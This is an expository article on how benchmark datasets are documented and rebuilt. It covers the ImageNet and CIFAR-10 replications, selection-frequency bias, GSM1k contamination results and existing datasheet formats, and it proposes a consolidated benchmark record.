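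A single label per item can make two different models look the same. Suppose five annotators label 100 items, all agreeing on 80 and splitting three to two on the other 20. One model matches the majority on all 80 clear items and 10 of the disputed ones. Another matches it on 75 clear items and 15 disputed ones. Both score 90%, but the first model's only "mistakes" are answers that two of the five annotators also gave, while the second gets five clear items wrong. If users can see the votes, they can tell these models apart and give partial credit for an answer that a large minority chose.

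But disagreement can also come from carelessness or bad instructions, and the vote totals for each label do not show the cause. Individual answers, labelled with an anonymous code for each annotator, give some clues. If one annotator often disagrees with everybody else, that person probably misunderstood the task or rushed. If most disagreement is between two neighbouring categories, their definitions probably overlap. If careful annotators disagree about scattered items, the items themselves may be ambiguous.

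Individual answers also let users replace the rule that turned votes into labels. OpenAI released all three ratings for each SWE-bench task it screened, so a researcher who finds the strict rule too harsh can restore the tasks that only one developer rejected, rescore the models and see whether the ranking changes. The developers also recorded the reasons for their ratings, which a later reviewer can use to distinguish a task that one person misread from a task with a real flaw that the other two missed.

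## What happened when ImageNet and other benchmarks were built again

If a benchmark's documentation is complete, another team should be able to follow it and build a new test set on which models score about the same. A new set made this way is a *replication*. Recht and colleagues attempted one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, using the original makers' records wherever they existed. Every model they tested scored lower on the new sets. Other researchers later attributed most of the ImageNet drop to how the team had worked around a gap in ImageNet's records.

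### What the original makers had published

CIFAR-10's makers published almost everything another team would need to rebuild the dataset. In a 2009 report they named their source, Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures gathered by typing about 75,000 nouns into search engines, with each picture filed under the noun that returned it. They explained how they chose the nouns for each class (pictures filed under "Chihuahua", for example, could go into the dog class) and how they removed near-duplicates. They also reprinted the instructions the student annotators followed.

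ImageNet's makers described their search terms, the grid of images that Mechanical Turk workers saw, and the instructions that came with it. The number of workers who had to accept an image depended on its class, and the makers never published these thresholds. In his doctoral thesis, Jia Deng, one of the makers, outlined the algorithm for setting the thresholds but left out details such as how many images went into the calculation. Recht and colleagues concluded that they could not reproduce the algorithm.

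They learned some other facts only by asking. Alex Berg, a co-author of the paper on the ImageNet competition, told them that the validation images came almost entirely from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, whereas the training images came from several search engines. He also told them how the makers had searched for near-duplicates.

Knowing the thresholds might not have been enough. The new team hired its workers several years after the original team hired theirs, and a rule such as "keep the image if seven in ten accept it" selects different images when the workers are stricter or more careless.

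### Following the steps again

For CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues went back to Tiny Images, which still had unused pictures under every noun. They found the exact copy of each CIFAR-10 image there to identify its noun, then collected new pictures under the 25 most common nouns in each class. Matching the nouns mattered because the most common one in the airplane class is "stealth bomber", and a new set full of airliners would have been a different test.

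One team member acted as the original student annotator, following the 2009 instructions and looking at existing CIFAR-10 images for each noun before choosing about 9,000 candidates. Another acted as the original researcher and rejected unclear pictures. The team drew 2,000 images in the original proportions, removed near-duplicates, and ran no model on the new images until the set was finished.

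The ImageNet replication recreated the validation set because most papers report scores on it. The team searched Flickr with the same kinds of terms as the original, mainly for photographs from the year after the original collection ended. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's "relevance" order might have depended on a model trained on ImageNet. The searches produced 208,145 candidate images.

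At least ten Mechanical Turk workers judged each candidate, in grids of 48 images with instructions based on the original ones. The team mixed some of the original validation images into every grid to see how the new workers judged them. They then chose ten candidates per class with the same spread of votes as the old images. Finally, they reviewed the set by hand in 33 rounds, replacing unsuitable images. In one round, about half of the "great white shark" pictures showed museum models or statues, which were rarer in the original set, so the team replaced some with pictures of live sharks.

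| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Size of new test set | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Best model, original score | 98.4% | 82.9% |
| Same model, new score | 95.5% | 72.2% |
| Drop across models | 3 to 15 points | 11 to 14 points |
| Fitted line for the new score | 1.69 × original − 72.7 | 1.11 × original − 20.2 |

The drops are large by the standards of the field. On CIFAR-10, the best model's error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. On ImageNet, the best model's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, close to the 89% achieved by the winner of the 2013 competition.

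The fitted lines predict a model's new score from its old one. On CIFAR-10, a model with 90% on the original test gets about 79.4% on the new one, and a model with 95% gets about 87.9%, so a five-point lead grows to 8.5 points. Because the line's slope is above 1, better models lose less accuracy. The order of the models barely changed. None of the 34 CIFAR-10 models moved more than four places. On ImageNet, the first-place model fell to third and the fourth-place model rose to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new images.

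The slopes are evidence against the explanation that accuracy dropped because researchers had gradually tuned their models to the quirks of the old test images. The best models were mostly the newest, and gradual tuning should have made the newest models lose the most. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning could still have caused about the same drop in every model, which would not show in the slope.

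They checked several other explanations on CIFAR-10:

- About 800 of the 10,000 original test images were near-copies of training images, and models got almost all of these right. Without them, a model with 93% would have scored about 0.6 points lower, which is a small part of its drop of more than eight points.
- Adjusting one model's training settings to suit the new images gained half a point at most.
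- Adding half of the new images to the training data raised accuracy on the other half from 84.9% to no more than 85.4%.
- Nine graduate students labelled the images that models found hardest in each set, and did slightly better on the new ones.

The team also trained a neural network to tell old test images from new ones. It was right 53.1% of the time at best, compared with 50% for guessing. CIFAR-10's records were therefore good enough to reproduce the look of the images, as far as this network could detect, but not the scores.

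### One filtering rule and fourteen points

Recht and colleagues suspected that the human judgements had affected their results, so they built two more ImageNet test sets from the same Flickr candidates. They changed only how they used each image's selection frequency, which is the share of workers who accepted its label. They reviewed all three sets by hand to remove wrong labels.

| Rule for choosing ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Change in accuracy from the original test | Change in five-guess accuracy |
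|---|---|---|---|
| Match the spread of votes on the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points | −8.2 points |
| Choose among images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points | −1.2 points |
| Take the images with the highest frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 points | +1.8 points |

The choice of rule changed the average score by about 14 points. On the original test, the scores of nearly all the neural networks in the study, which covered several years of progress, spanned a range of about the same width. A datasheet that recorded only that "at least ten workers checked every image" would be accurate for all three sets, but its readers could not tell whether to expect a score 2 points above the original or 12 points below it.

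The new images in the middle row had an average selection frequency of 0.85, compared with 0.71 for the original validation images when the new workers judged them. The new images should have been easier, yet models did three points worse on them. Either something else about the new images made them hard, or the measured frequencies were not comparable between old and new images.

### How matching made the new images harder

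Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argue that the measured frequencies were not comparable. They illustrate the problem with two piles of coins, one in which every coin always lands heads and one in which every coin is fair. Someone looks for coins in the second pile that match the first by flipping each one ten times and keeping those that land heads every time. About one fair coin in 1,000 will pass. These coins have the same recorded flips as the trick coins, but they will land heads about half the time on the next ten flips.

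Votes from ten workers are a similarly rough measurement. If 70% of all workers would accept an image, the share among ten of them has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 14 percentage points. Most raw Flickr results are poor matches for their search term, so a Flickr image that scores 0.75 is more likely to have a true frequency (the share of all workers who would accept it) below 0.75 than above it. ImageNet's images had already passed a quality filter, so an ImageNet image with the same score is more likely to have a true frequency above 0.75. Matching new images to old ones by measured frequency therefore gives a new set with lower true frequencies on average.

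Engstrom and colleagues work out the size of this effect in a simplified model. They describe the true frequencies with beta distributions, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. A Beta(α, β) distribution has a mean of α / (α + β). Suppose the Flickr candidates follow Beta(α, β) and the ImageNet images follow Beta(α + 1, β), which has a higher mean. If n workers judge each candidate and the team matches on the measured frequencies, the true frequencies in the new set follow a mixture:

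new set = n / (n + α + β) × ImageNet distribution + (α + β) / (n + α + β) × Flickr distribution

The formula follows from how often each candidate enters the new set. If the team knew each image's true frequency s, it would include images at a rate proportional to s, because that is the ratio between the two curves. But it only knows that k of the n workers accepted the image, so it uses the corresponding ratio for counts, which is proportional to k + α. An image with true frequency s is accepted by ns workers on average, so it enters the new set at a rate proportional to ns + α. The ns term selects images as intended, but the constant α lets in candidates regardless of quality, and those follow the Flickr distribution.

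With α = β = 2, the Flickr candidates have a mean frequency of 0.5, and the ImageNet images have a mean of 0.6. With ten workers per image, the ImageNet distribution gets a weight of 10/14, and the mean of the new set is 10/14 × 0.6 + 4/14 × 0.5, or about 0.571. With forty workers, the weight is 40/44 and the mean rises to about 0.591, but it stays below 0.6 for any finite number of workers.

The real data fit this account. Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each image in the new ImageNet set and in a sample of the original. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. Both figures rose, probably because Engstrom and colleagues paid workers more and accepted only those with good records. These changes are unlikely to explain why the order reversed, because workers did not know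 which set an image came from.

The change of workers could still explain the result, so Engstrom and colleagues also reanalysed the votes that Recht and colleagues had collected. When they repeated the matching with five votes per image instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as the theory predicts for noisier measurements. When they matched on half of the votes and checked with the other half, the first half overestimated the selection frequency by two to three points.

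They then estimated how models would score on the new images if these had the same true frequencies as the originals. Weighting the new images by the frequencies from 40 workers cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty votes still give a noisy estimate, so they corrected for the remaining noise in two ways. A standard method, recomputing the result with one worker left out at a time, gave a drop of 4.6 points. A statistical model of the true frequencies gave 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. Either correction removes at least 60% of the original drop. Some of the remaining drop may come from differences between individual workers that the analysis ignores.

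In this analysis, the correction also lowers the slope of the fitted line for ImageNet from 1.13 to 1.01, with a margin of error of 0.09. Better models no longer clearly lose less accuracy than weaker ones, so the line is weaker evidence that researchers had not tuned their models to the old test.

Models still misclassify many more of the new photographs than of the old ones, even though the new photographs are correctly labelled. After the correction, however, most of this drop in accuracy comes from photographs that people also accept less readily as matching their labels, and much less of it from some unknown difference between two equally clear sets.

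The bias is directly linked to the missing thresholds. If Recht and colleagues had known the original voting rule, they could have applied it to new candidates instead of matching frequencies. Noisy votes would have caused mistakes, but they caused the same kind of mistakes in the original, so the two sets would have stayed comparable as long as the workers behaved alike. To check whether workers behave alike, the team recommends that dataset makers give their annotators a standard labelling test and publish the results. It also recommends releasing the code that built the dataset, since a written description of so many small choices is almost never complete.

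### GSM1k, a rebuilt language benchmark

For language models, a rebuilt test can also help detect contamination. GSM8k, which OpenAI released in 2021, contains about 8,500 arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI (2024) suspected that some high scores came from exposure to these problems. Scale AI commissioned a new set of 1,205 problems, GSM1k, and kept it private.

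GSM8k's published solutions mark each calculation, which gave the team a rough count of the steps in every problem. Annotators saw three GSM8k problems with the same number of steps and wrote a new one to match, without help from a language model. Other annotators solved each new problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded it if the two answers differed. Of the 2,108 problems written, 1,419 passed this check and 1,375 passed a final quality review. The team then dropped 170 so that the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8k, since language models make more mistakes with big numbers. The size of an answer is known exactly, so matching on it does not produce the bias that noisy votes produced in the ImageNet replication.

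Zhang and colleagues tested in three ways how closely the new problems matched those in GSM8k. People looking for the one new problem among five picked it 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.36 new problems and 4.07 old ones, so the new set may be slightly easier. Two language models whose training data predated GSM8k did about equally well on both sets.

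Some models lost up to eight percentage points of accuracy, and nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families lost some, but the leading 2024 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lost little or nothing. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by contrast, every model lost accuracy. A harder test should lower every model's score, so a loss confined to certain models suggests that the cause is how their developers trained or chose them.

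Exposure to the test questions is probably part of the cause. Models that assigned a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8k problems tended to lose more accuracy, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Two versions of one Mistral model assigned the lowest and highest probabilities of any model, yet lost similar amounts. The Llemma models assigned high probabilities but lost almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers may have trained on material that resembles the benchmark, or released whichever version of a model scored best on it.

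A datasheet for GSM8k could not have shown which models would score lower on the rebuilt test, because the benchmark's makers had no control over what developers did after its release. The rebuilt test measured the drops directly. The models whose scores fell had still learned some arithmetic. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, lost six points but solved more than half of the new problems.

### If rankings survive, do the details matter?

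The many people who use benchmarks only to choose between models could argue that they don't need a detailed record of how a test was made, since the same models came out on top when the test changed. *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024) provides the strongest support for this view.

Salaudeen and Hardt designed ImageNot to match ImageNet in size and differ from it in almost everything else. It has 1,000 classes with 1,000 images each. They chose classes that do not occur in ImageNet and took the images from LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned pictures from the web. A program picked the images whose captions best matched the class definition, and no person checked any label. They then trained nine well-known model designs from scratch, from AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, to designs from the 2020s. Each design got the same budget for adjusting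 its training settings.

The nine designs ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the proportional gains were similar, with the best design scoring about 1.5 times as high as AlexNet on both datasets. Since a crude, automatically labelled dataset gave the same ranking, researchers probably did not need to know ImageNet's voting thresholds to decide which design was better.

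Hardt notes in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that popular models also rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the order on ImageNet stays mostly the same whether researchers allow one guess per image, allow five, or accept several labels as correct.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how scores can fall while the order holds. Each image has a difficulty, which varies from image to image along a bell curve, and each model has a single level of skill. The chance of a correct answer depends on the skill minus the difficulty. If the difficulties have mean μ and standard deviation σ, a model with skill s has an accuracy of

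accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Take σ = 1 and two models with skills of 1.3 and 0.9. On a test with a mean difficulty of 0, they score 82% and 74%. If the mean difficulty rises to 0.5, they score 71% and 61%. Both lose more than ten points, the weaker one loses more, and the order stays the same, which is roughly what happened on the new ImageNet images.

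The team presents this only as a possible mechanism, but it shows that the argument from stable rankings depends on one number being able to describe each model's skill. If it can, a harder test preserves the order. The order can change if a model is good at one kind of image and bad at another, or if it has learned something that helps on only one of the tests.

SigLIP 2, a general image model, had not trained on RVL-CDIP, the benchmark of scanned pages. On the original test it did far worse than models trained on the benchmark, but it did far better than them on the auditors' new pages from other sources. Someone who chose a model by its rank on RVL-CDIP would have chosen wrongly for modern documents. The age and labelling habits of the benchmark's source archive explain much of this, and a datasheet can record both.

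ImageNot avoids such reversals partly because Salaudeen and Hardt trained each design from scratch on the new data before ranking it. Most users instead choose among finished models that have already learned from particular datasets. Salaudeen and Hardt caution that stable rankings of designs do not imply that a benchmark's scores validly measure what a model can do.

Rankings of model designs can also lose their value when the images come from a different kind of source. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023), Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt took 19 models with ImageNet scores of 57% to 83% and trained them further on six practical tasks. The tasks included detecting diabetic eye disease, skin cancer and diseased cassava leaves, and identifying animals in photographs from automatic cameras.

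Among models that scored above 70% on ImageNet, scoring ten points higher there went with a gain of half a point or less, on a 100-point scale, on four of the six tasks. The gain was about one point on the animal photographs and three on the images of proteins in cells. The models still had room to improve. On the eye-disease task, more training data and altered copies of the images raised scores, but even with these additions ResNet-152 scored slightly worse than the smaller ResNet-50.

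ImageNot and Fang and colleagues' study seem to conflict, but they use images from different sources. ImageNet and ImageNot both consist of pictures that people had put on the web. Fang and colleagues found that the same was true of all 12 datasets in an earlier study, which had reported consistent gains from better ImageNet models. For their own study, they deliberately chose tasks whose images came from elsewhere, such as satellites and eye clinics. Source may not be the whole explanation, because these datasets are also small, with fewer than 50,000 training images each, and the animal photographs show that ImageNet progress sometimes carries over. But a reader who wants to know whether an ImageNet ranking is relevant to a new set of images should at least know that ImageNet's images came from web searches.

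Even advocates of rankings are less confident about them for language models. Hardt writes in the essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that the stability of the ImageNet years does not extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks into one ranking, where adding weak models to the comparison can change the order of the leading ones. Hardt also warns that a worse model may rank higher because its training included more material like the test, and suggests training every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them.

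Results on GSM1k give some support to this warning. Zhang and colleagues also tested several lesser-known models near the top of a public leaderboard, and many of them did substantially worse on the new problems. Since other models' scores dropped little or not at all, a lead of a few points on GSM8k was weak evidence that one model was better than another.

Even a perfectly stable ranking doesn't help with some decisions. The best model in the study by Recht and colleagues scored 82.9% on the original ImageNet images and 72.2% on the new ones, and ranked in the top three both times. A developer who needs at least 80% accuracy on photographs would accept it on the first score and reject it on the second. Comparisons with people have the same problem. Shankar and colleagues found that people were equally accurate on the original and new images, while every model did worse on the new ones.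 A model that matched people on the original images would therefore be less accurate than them on the new ones.

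## What a benchmark datasheet should record

ImageNet's makers never published the voting thresholds that Recht and colleagues later needed. A form with a question about thresholds might have reminded the makers to include them. Researchers have since proposed several standard forms for documenting datasets and benchmarks, but none of the main ones covers every choice that can affect a score, so benchmark makers need to combine them.

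### What the existing formats cover

Three formats apply to any dataset, whether people use it for training or testing. The datasheet that Gebru and colleagues proposed is a list of questions that a dataset's makers answer in prose. Bender and Friedman proposed data statements for language data in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018). The current version, in McMillan-Major and Bender's *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements* (2024), has 17 headings, several of them about the people whose language the data contain and the people who label the data.

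Croissant is a machine-readable format for describing datasets. The *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) from MLCommons, an association with members from industry and universities, covers a dataset's files, structure and splits. MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) adds 20 "responsible AI" fields on matters such as collection, labelling and limitations. Croissant builds on a vocabulary that search engines such as Google Dataset Search can index, as *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) explains. According to the Open Data Institute, more than 800,000 datasets on the hosting site Hugging Face alone carry Croissant metadata.

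The other three formats are for benchmarks and evaluations. *BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Piorkowski and colleagues, 2024) offers a template for documenting tests of language models. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) covers evaluations of any kind with a 27-question form. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) provides a long reporting checklist, drawn from 52 papers on evaluation practice, and a website that gathers published results and benchmark descriptions.

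| Format | Sample questions or fields | Gaps in the four kinds of record |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheets | "Are there recommended data splits"; "what was the sampling strategy" | No question on the choice of categories, the number of items in each, or annotator agreement |
| Data statements | "specify topics, keywords, or other filters used and the reasons for choosing each" | No heading for the choice of labels; shares only for kinds of text, such as radio news and talk shows |
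| Croissant's responsible-AI fields | annotationsPerItem: "Number of human labels per dataset item" | No field for the choice of categories; class shares are one item within a longer description of the annotation |
| BenchmarkCards | Interpretation: "Guide to understanding score ranges and their significance" | No field for the choice of categories or class counts; a single field for all of annotation |
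| Eval Factsheets | Input Source; Judge; Robustness Measures; Known Limitations | No heading for the choice of categories or class counts |
| Evaluation Cards (checklist) | "How is correctness defined for the task" | No item on the choice of categories; class balance comes in only through splits, subgroup scores and weighting |

None of the six forms has a separate heading for the choice of categories. A maker could complete any of them for ImageNet without mentioning that 118 of its 1,000 classes are dog breeds. The forms cover class distribution little better. Gebru and colleagues ask for the shares of "subpopulations", but only in datasets about people, and their examples are age and gender. The makers of a spam benchmark could reasonably answer every question on the datasheet without stating how many of the messages were spam.

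A program can find Croissant's responsible-AI fields but may not be able to use their contents, because 19 of the 20 hold free text, including the one for the number of labels per item. One of MLCommons' own examples describes DICES, a set of chatbot conversations that people rated for safety. It gives the pool size, 8,000 conversations, in the middle of a paragraph about how people wrote them, and its name field says "DICES-30" although it describes DICES-350. Another example, on satellite images of burnt land, gives the number and size of the images in the field for the type of collection, which should hold a value such as "Web Scraping".

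Automatic checks would have trouble catching slips like these. NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, gives authors a tool that checks whether a Croissant file is valid and complete enough and whether the data will load. A wrong entry in the right format can pass all of these checks. This year the conference made the responsible-AI fields compulsory for new datasets (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026, *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*).

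### Why a record of the data is not enough

Reuel and colleagues show that the same questions can produce very different scores for the same model. Seven sources publish results for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. One gives the model QwQ-32B 76.4%, and another gives it 12.0%. Of the 172 models that at least two sources had tested, 82 had scores more than five points apart. Even a perfect datasheet for the questions would be the same for all seven sources, so it could not explain these gaps. The more likely causes are differences in the prompt, the limit on the length of replies, and the program that extracts the answer from the reply. A low length limit, for instance, would cut off a model that reasons at length before answering.

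Sokol and colleagues define a benchmark as a dataset together with its metrics and processing steps. For language models, the steps that most need recording are those that turn a question into a prompt and a reply into a score. The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* includes a useful question about scoring: "how are refusals, malformed outputs, partial answers, or parser failures classified?" If one group counts unreadable replies as wrong and another counts them as missing, they will publish different percentages for the same replies.

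Many benchmarks now use a language model as the judge, and a judge makes mistakes of its own. Suppose it accepts a share c of the correct replies and a share w of the wrong ones. A model whose true accuracy is a then gets

score = c × a + w × (1 − a)

If a judge marks c = 95% of right answers and w = 10% of wrong answers as correct, a model that is right 60% of the time scores 61%, and one that is right 50% of the time scores 52.5%. The judge's errors shrink a ten-point lead to 8.5 points. A reader who knows c and w can recover the true accuracy, a = (score − w) / (c − w). This correction works only if c and w are the same for every model, and they may not be if the judge gives higher marks to replies written in its own style.

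Benchmark makers more often report the judge's rate of agreement with people, which is much less useful. If a judge agrees with people on 90% of a model's replies, the model's score could be anywhere from ten points too high, if the judge's mistakes are all lenient, to ten points too low, if they are all harsh. In their card for MT-Bench, which uses GPT-4 to judge conversations, Bordes and colleagues report 80% agreement with human preferences and warn that the judge "prefers certain styles". A reader cannot learn from either entry which models the judge favoured, or by how much.

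A datasheet should also record how the benchmark's makers intend its score to be interpreted. Bordes and colleagues distinguish evaluations for developing a model, choosing between models, deciding whether to release one, and research. A quick test that helps engineers find faults may be a poor basis for a release decision. The field for out-of-scope uses in BenchmarkCards could hold such warnings, but it is easy to fill badly. The card for BBQ, a test of social bias in question answering, gives "Deploying models without addressing biases", which is sound advice but isn't about the score. Another line of the card limits the test to certain kinds of bias and to US English, so a more useful entry could be that a good BBQ score is no evidence about bias in other languages.

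Some of these details belong to the benchmark and others to each run of it. The benchmark's makers should publish the standard prompt, the scoring program and the name and version of the judge. Whoever reports a score should state the settings they used and which part of the benchmark they ran. Reuel and colleagues trace a published claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and find that the figure is accuracy on the advanced part of a 500-problem version run by Artificial Analysis.

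### A consolidated record

The following record combines the useful parts of the six formats with the details that readers of ImageNet, RVL-CDIP, SimpleQA and other benchmarks turned out to need.

| Item | Form | Inference it permits |
|---|---|---|
| **Collection** | | |
| Source of each item, with the dates of its creation, publication and collection | File, one row per item | Which new data resemble the test; whether the source alone predicts the label; whether a model could have trained on the item |
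| Search queries | File | Which examples of a category could have entered |
| Pool size before filtering and after each filter | Numbers | Limits on the score for the whole pool: if a share k survived and a model scores s, between k × s and k × s + (1 − k) |
| Rule for each filter, any model it used, and whether the people filtering saw the items | Prose, with model version | Whether the test is harder or more uniform than its pool, and which models the filter put at a disadvantage |
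| Splitting rule | Prose | Whether the score covers new patients, authors or sites |
| Overlap checks: data searched, definition of a match, matches found, miss rate | Numbers and prose | How much of the score could come from memory |
| Marks left by the source | Prose, plus the score of a model that sees only the marks | Whether a shortcut is available |
| **Label selection** | | |
| Categories considered, kept and dropped, with definitions | File | Which distinctions the score covers |
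| Single-label rule, and any other valid labels | Prose and file | Whether a "wrong" answer is really wrong |
| **Class distribution** | | |
| Counts per class, or per topic and answer type | Numbers | The score from guessing; the uncertainty for each class |
| Natural frequencies, with place and period | Numbers | Accuracy and precision at realistic rates |
| How the makers found examples of rare classes | Prose | Whether that correction is safe |
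| **Annotation** | | |
| Instructions and examples | File | What the labels mean; whether annotators copied the examples |
| Number of annotators, their training, selection and pay | Numbers and prose | Whether they were able and motivated to answer correctly |
| Per-item annotator answers, with anonymous codes | File | Agreement; partial credit; the effect of another voting rule |
| Rule that turned answers into a label, with every threshold | Program or prose | How to build a comparable new test |
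| Later checks, with date, sample and error rate | Numbers | The highest score that an accurate model could reach |
| **Scoring and use** | | |
| Prompt, settings, scoring program, judge and version | File | Whether two published scores are comparable |
| Judge's error rates on correct and on wrong replies | Numbers | A corrected score |
| Known limits on generalisation, with scores on data from a second source | Prose and numbers | Which claims about new data the makers have tested |
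| Changes between versions | File | Whether an old score still applies |

A datasheet should record each entry in a form that suits how readers will use it. They need numbers for anything they will put into a formula, files for anything they may want to recount or decide again, and prose for reasons. A sentence such as "we removed low-quality items" gives the reason for a filter but doesn't help readers estimate its effect. They can work out limits on that effect from the pool sizes before and after filtering.

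Prose also has to explain what insiders take for granted. For *Healthsheet* (2022), Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues interviewed 21 specialists while adapting the datasheet to medical data. A participant with clinical knowledge said they would understand what a set of X-rays from one hospital's neonatal unit meant, "but most people don't". The same participant pointed out that what counts as a heart attack in a dataset depends on whether its makers defined it by blood test or by symptoms. In both cases, a form could be complete and accurate but still not help an outsider understand the data. McMillan-Major and Bender suggest that someone from outside the project interview a team member, using the headings as questions, to find out which answers need more detail.

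The file of individual answers raises a privacy problem. McMillan-Major and Bender advise makers to report annotators' ages, genders and backgrounds for the whole dataset, not for each individual. But anyone who wants to know, for example, whether older annotators judged the items differently needs answers linked to ages. Makers can run that comparison before release and publish the result, while identifying annotators in the public file only by a code. They can already report systematic disagreement between social groups in MLCommons' field for the analysis of annotations.

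A maker who keeps the test private, as Scale AI did with GSM1k, can still publish most of the record, because pool sizes, filters, instructions and class counts reveal very little about individual questions. The file of sources is more sensitive, because a list of web pages could lead a developer to the answers. McMillan-Major and Bender advise makers to say so when they don't know something. Otherwise a reader can't tell a filter the makers never applied from one they forgot to mention.

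The datasheet has 21 rows, but most of the long entries are files that the makers produce anyway, such as the list of search queries, the instructions and the log of annotators' answers. The record doesn't need a new format either. Makers can publish the files with the dataset, put the numbers in a short table, and use existing Croissant fields, such as the one for limitations, to point to them. Gebru and colleagues accept that any datasheet takes time, and that makers will probably write one only if it fits into the way they already work. They add that the contents may expose the organisation to legal risk.

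### The record filled in for RVL-CDIP

RVL-CDIP, a benchmark of scanned pages, is a good test of the record because auditors re-examined it 11 years after its release. The second column shows what the original makers documented, according to the auditors, and the third shows what the auditors could add.

| Item | Makers, 2015 | Auditors, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Source and dates | Archive of documents from tobacco lawsuits | The archive ends in 2006 |
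| Pool size | About seven million documents, for 400,000 pages | No addition |
| Marks left by the source | *Empty* | Identification codes on 92% of a sample of pages |
| Overlap between training and test pages | *Empty* | 35.2% of test pages, by a method that finds 82.9% of duplicates |
| Category definitions | *Empty* | New definitions, after reading 1,000 pages per category |
| Single-label rule | A warning that the categories overlap | 1.5% of pages fit several categories |
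| Counts per class | Anyone can count the labels | Anyone can count the labels |
| Natural frequencies | *Empty* | *Empty* |
| Instructions to annotators | *Empty* | *Empty* for the original labels |
| Per-item answers | The archive's own tag | A second judgement on every page |
| Label error rate | A warning that some tags are missing or wrong | 10.5%, by the auditors' criteria |
| Scoring inputs | Images, with no standard text version | Gains of 4.1 to 8.3 points from switching text-recognition programs |
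| Limits on generalisation | The name of the source | Image models score 21.6 to 27.9 points lower on pages from elsewhere |

The makers left five cells empty, and the audit filled three of them. The labelling instructions are still missing because the auditors could define what "budget" ought to mean but could not find out what it meant to the people who tagged the archive. A model that scores 98.8% has learned those people's habits, but there is no description of the habits to compare it with. The natural frequencies are also missing, because finding them would require a separate survey of the offices or archives where someone wants to use the model. Without them, a reader can't convert an RVL-CDIP score into the precision to expect there.

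A filled-in cell can be nearly as uninformative as an empty one. Bordes and colleagues' card for ImageNet gives a size of 14 million images and a test set of 100,000. The first figure is for the whole collection and the second is for the competition, which used only 1,000 of the collection's categories, a number the card omits. The entry under "Robustness Measures" is "Extensive annotation procedures", which would be true whatever the voting threshold. Their card for HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs, leaves size blank, although the number of problems, 164, appears further down among the limitations. In the BBQ card by Sokol and colleagues, the entire entry for annotation is "Crowdsourced validation". Each of these cards describes a benchmark that other people built, which may explain some of the vagueness.

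### What can be added later and what is lost

Anyone with the files can add some entries at any time, such as counts per class, duplicates and visible marks. Rostamzadeh and colleagues describe how researchers wrote a datasheet for BookCorpus, a collection of books for training language models, after companies had already used it. The researchers found several thousand duplicated books and a heavy skew towards certain genres.

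For other entries, new annotators can partly replace the original ones. They can estimate the error rate, find other valid labels and measure how readily people accept each image, but they won't reproduce the original judgements. The better-paid workers that Engstrom and colleagues hired, for instance, accepted ImageNet's images more often than earlier workers had. Relabelling records what today's annotators think, which helps to judge whether the labels are right but not to reconstruct who or what the original filter let through.

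Entries about what the makers left out depend on whether the source survives. Recht and colleagues could rebuild CIFAR-10 because Tiny Images still existed, but nobody can measure what FB15k-237 omits, because its snapshot of Freebase is no longer available. Similarly, a team that searches Twitter for hateful words and keeps only the matches cannot later recover the natural frequency of hateful tweets, because people delete tweets and platforms close accounts and restrict access.

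A datasheet should record a benchmark's source so that readers don't have to find a co-author to learn it, as Recht and colleagues did for ImageNet's validation images. McMillan-Major and Bender recommend drafting the documentation before collection starts, because people forget the reasons for their decisions by the time the dataset is released. Gebru and colleagues likewise ask dataset makers to read all the datasheet questions before collecting anything.

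If nobody saves them, these are usually gone for good:

- each annotator's original answers;
- the thresholds and the version of the program that applied them;
- the items that the makers rejected, or at least their number and the reason for each;
- the exact instructions, if the makers revised them during the work;
- what a search engine returned on the day;
- the replies of any model that the makers used as a filter, once its developer withdraws it.

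Saving each annotator's answers takes little storage. Ten yes-or-no answers for each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would make 500,000 rows. At about 20 bytes per row, for an image number, an annotator code and the answer, the file would take up 10 megabytes. A benchmark maker with time for only part of the record should therefore save these answers first and leave the class counts and duplicate searches for later.

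Automation does not change this order, because a program can extract only what somebody has published. Reuel and colleagues fill in most of their benchmark descriptions with a program that uses a language model to extract details from papers and dataset pages. Such a program can save makers a lot of typing, and it flags entries that match the source poorly. For ImageNet, it would have found the search terms but left the thresholds blank.

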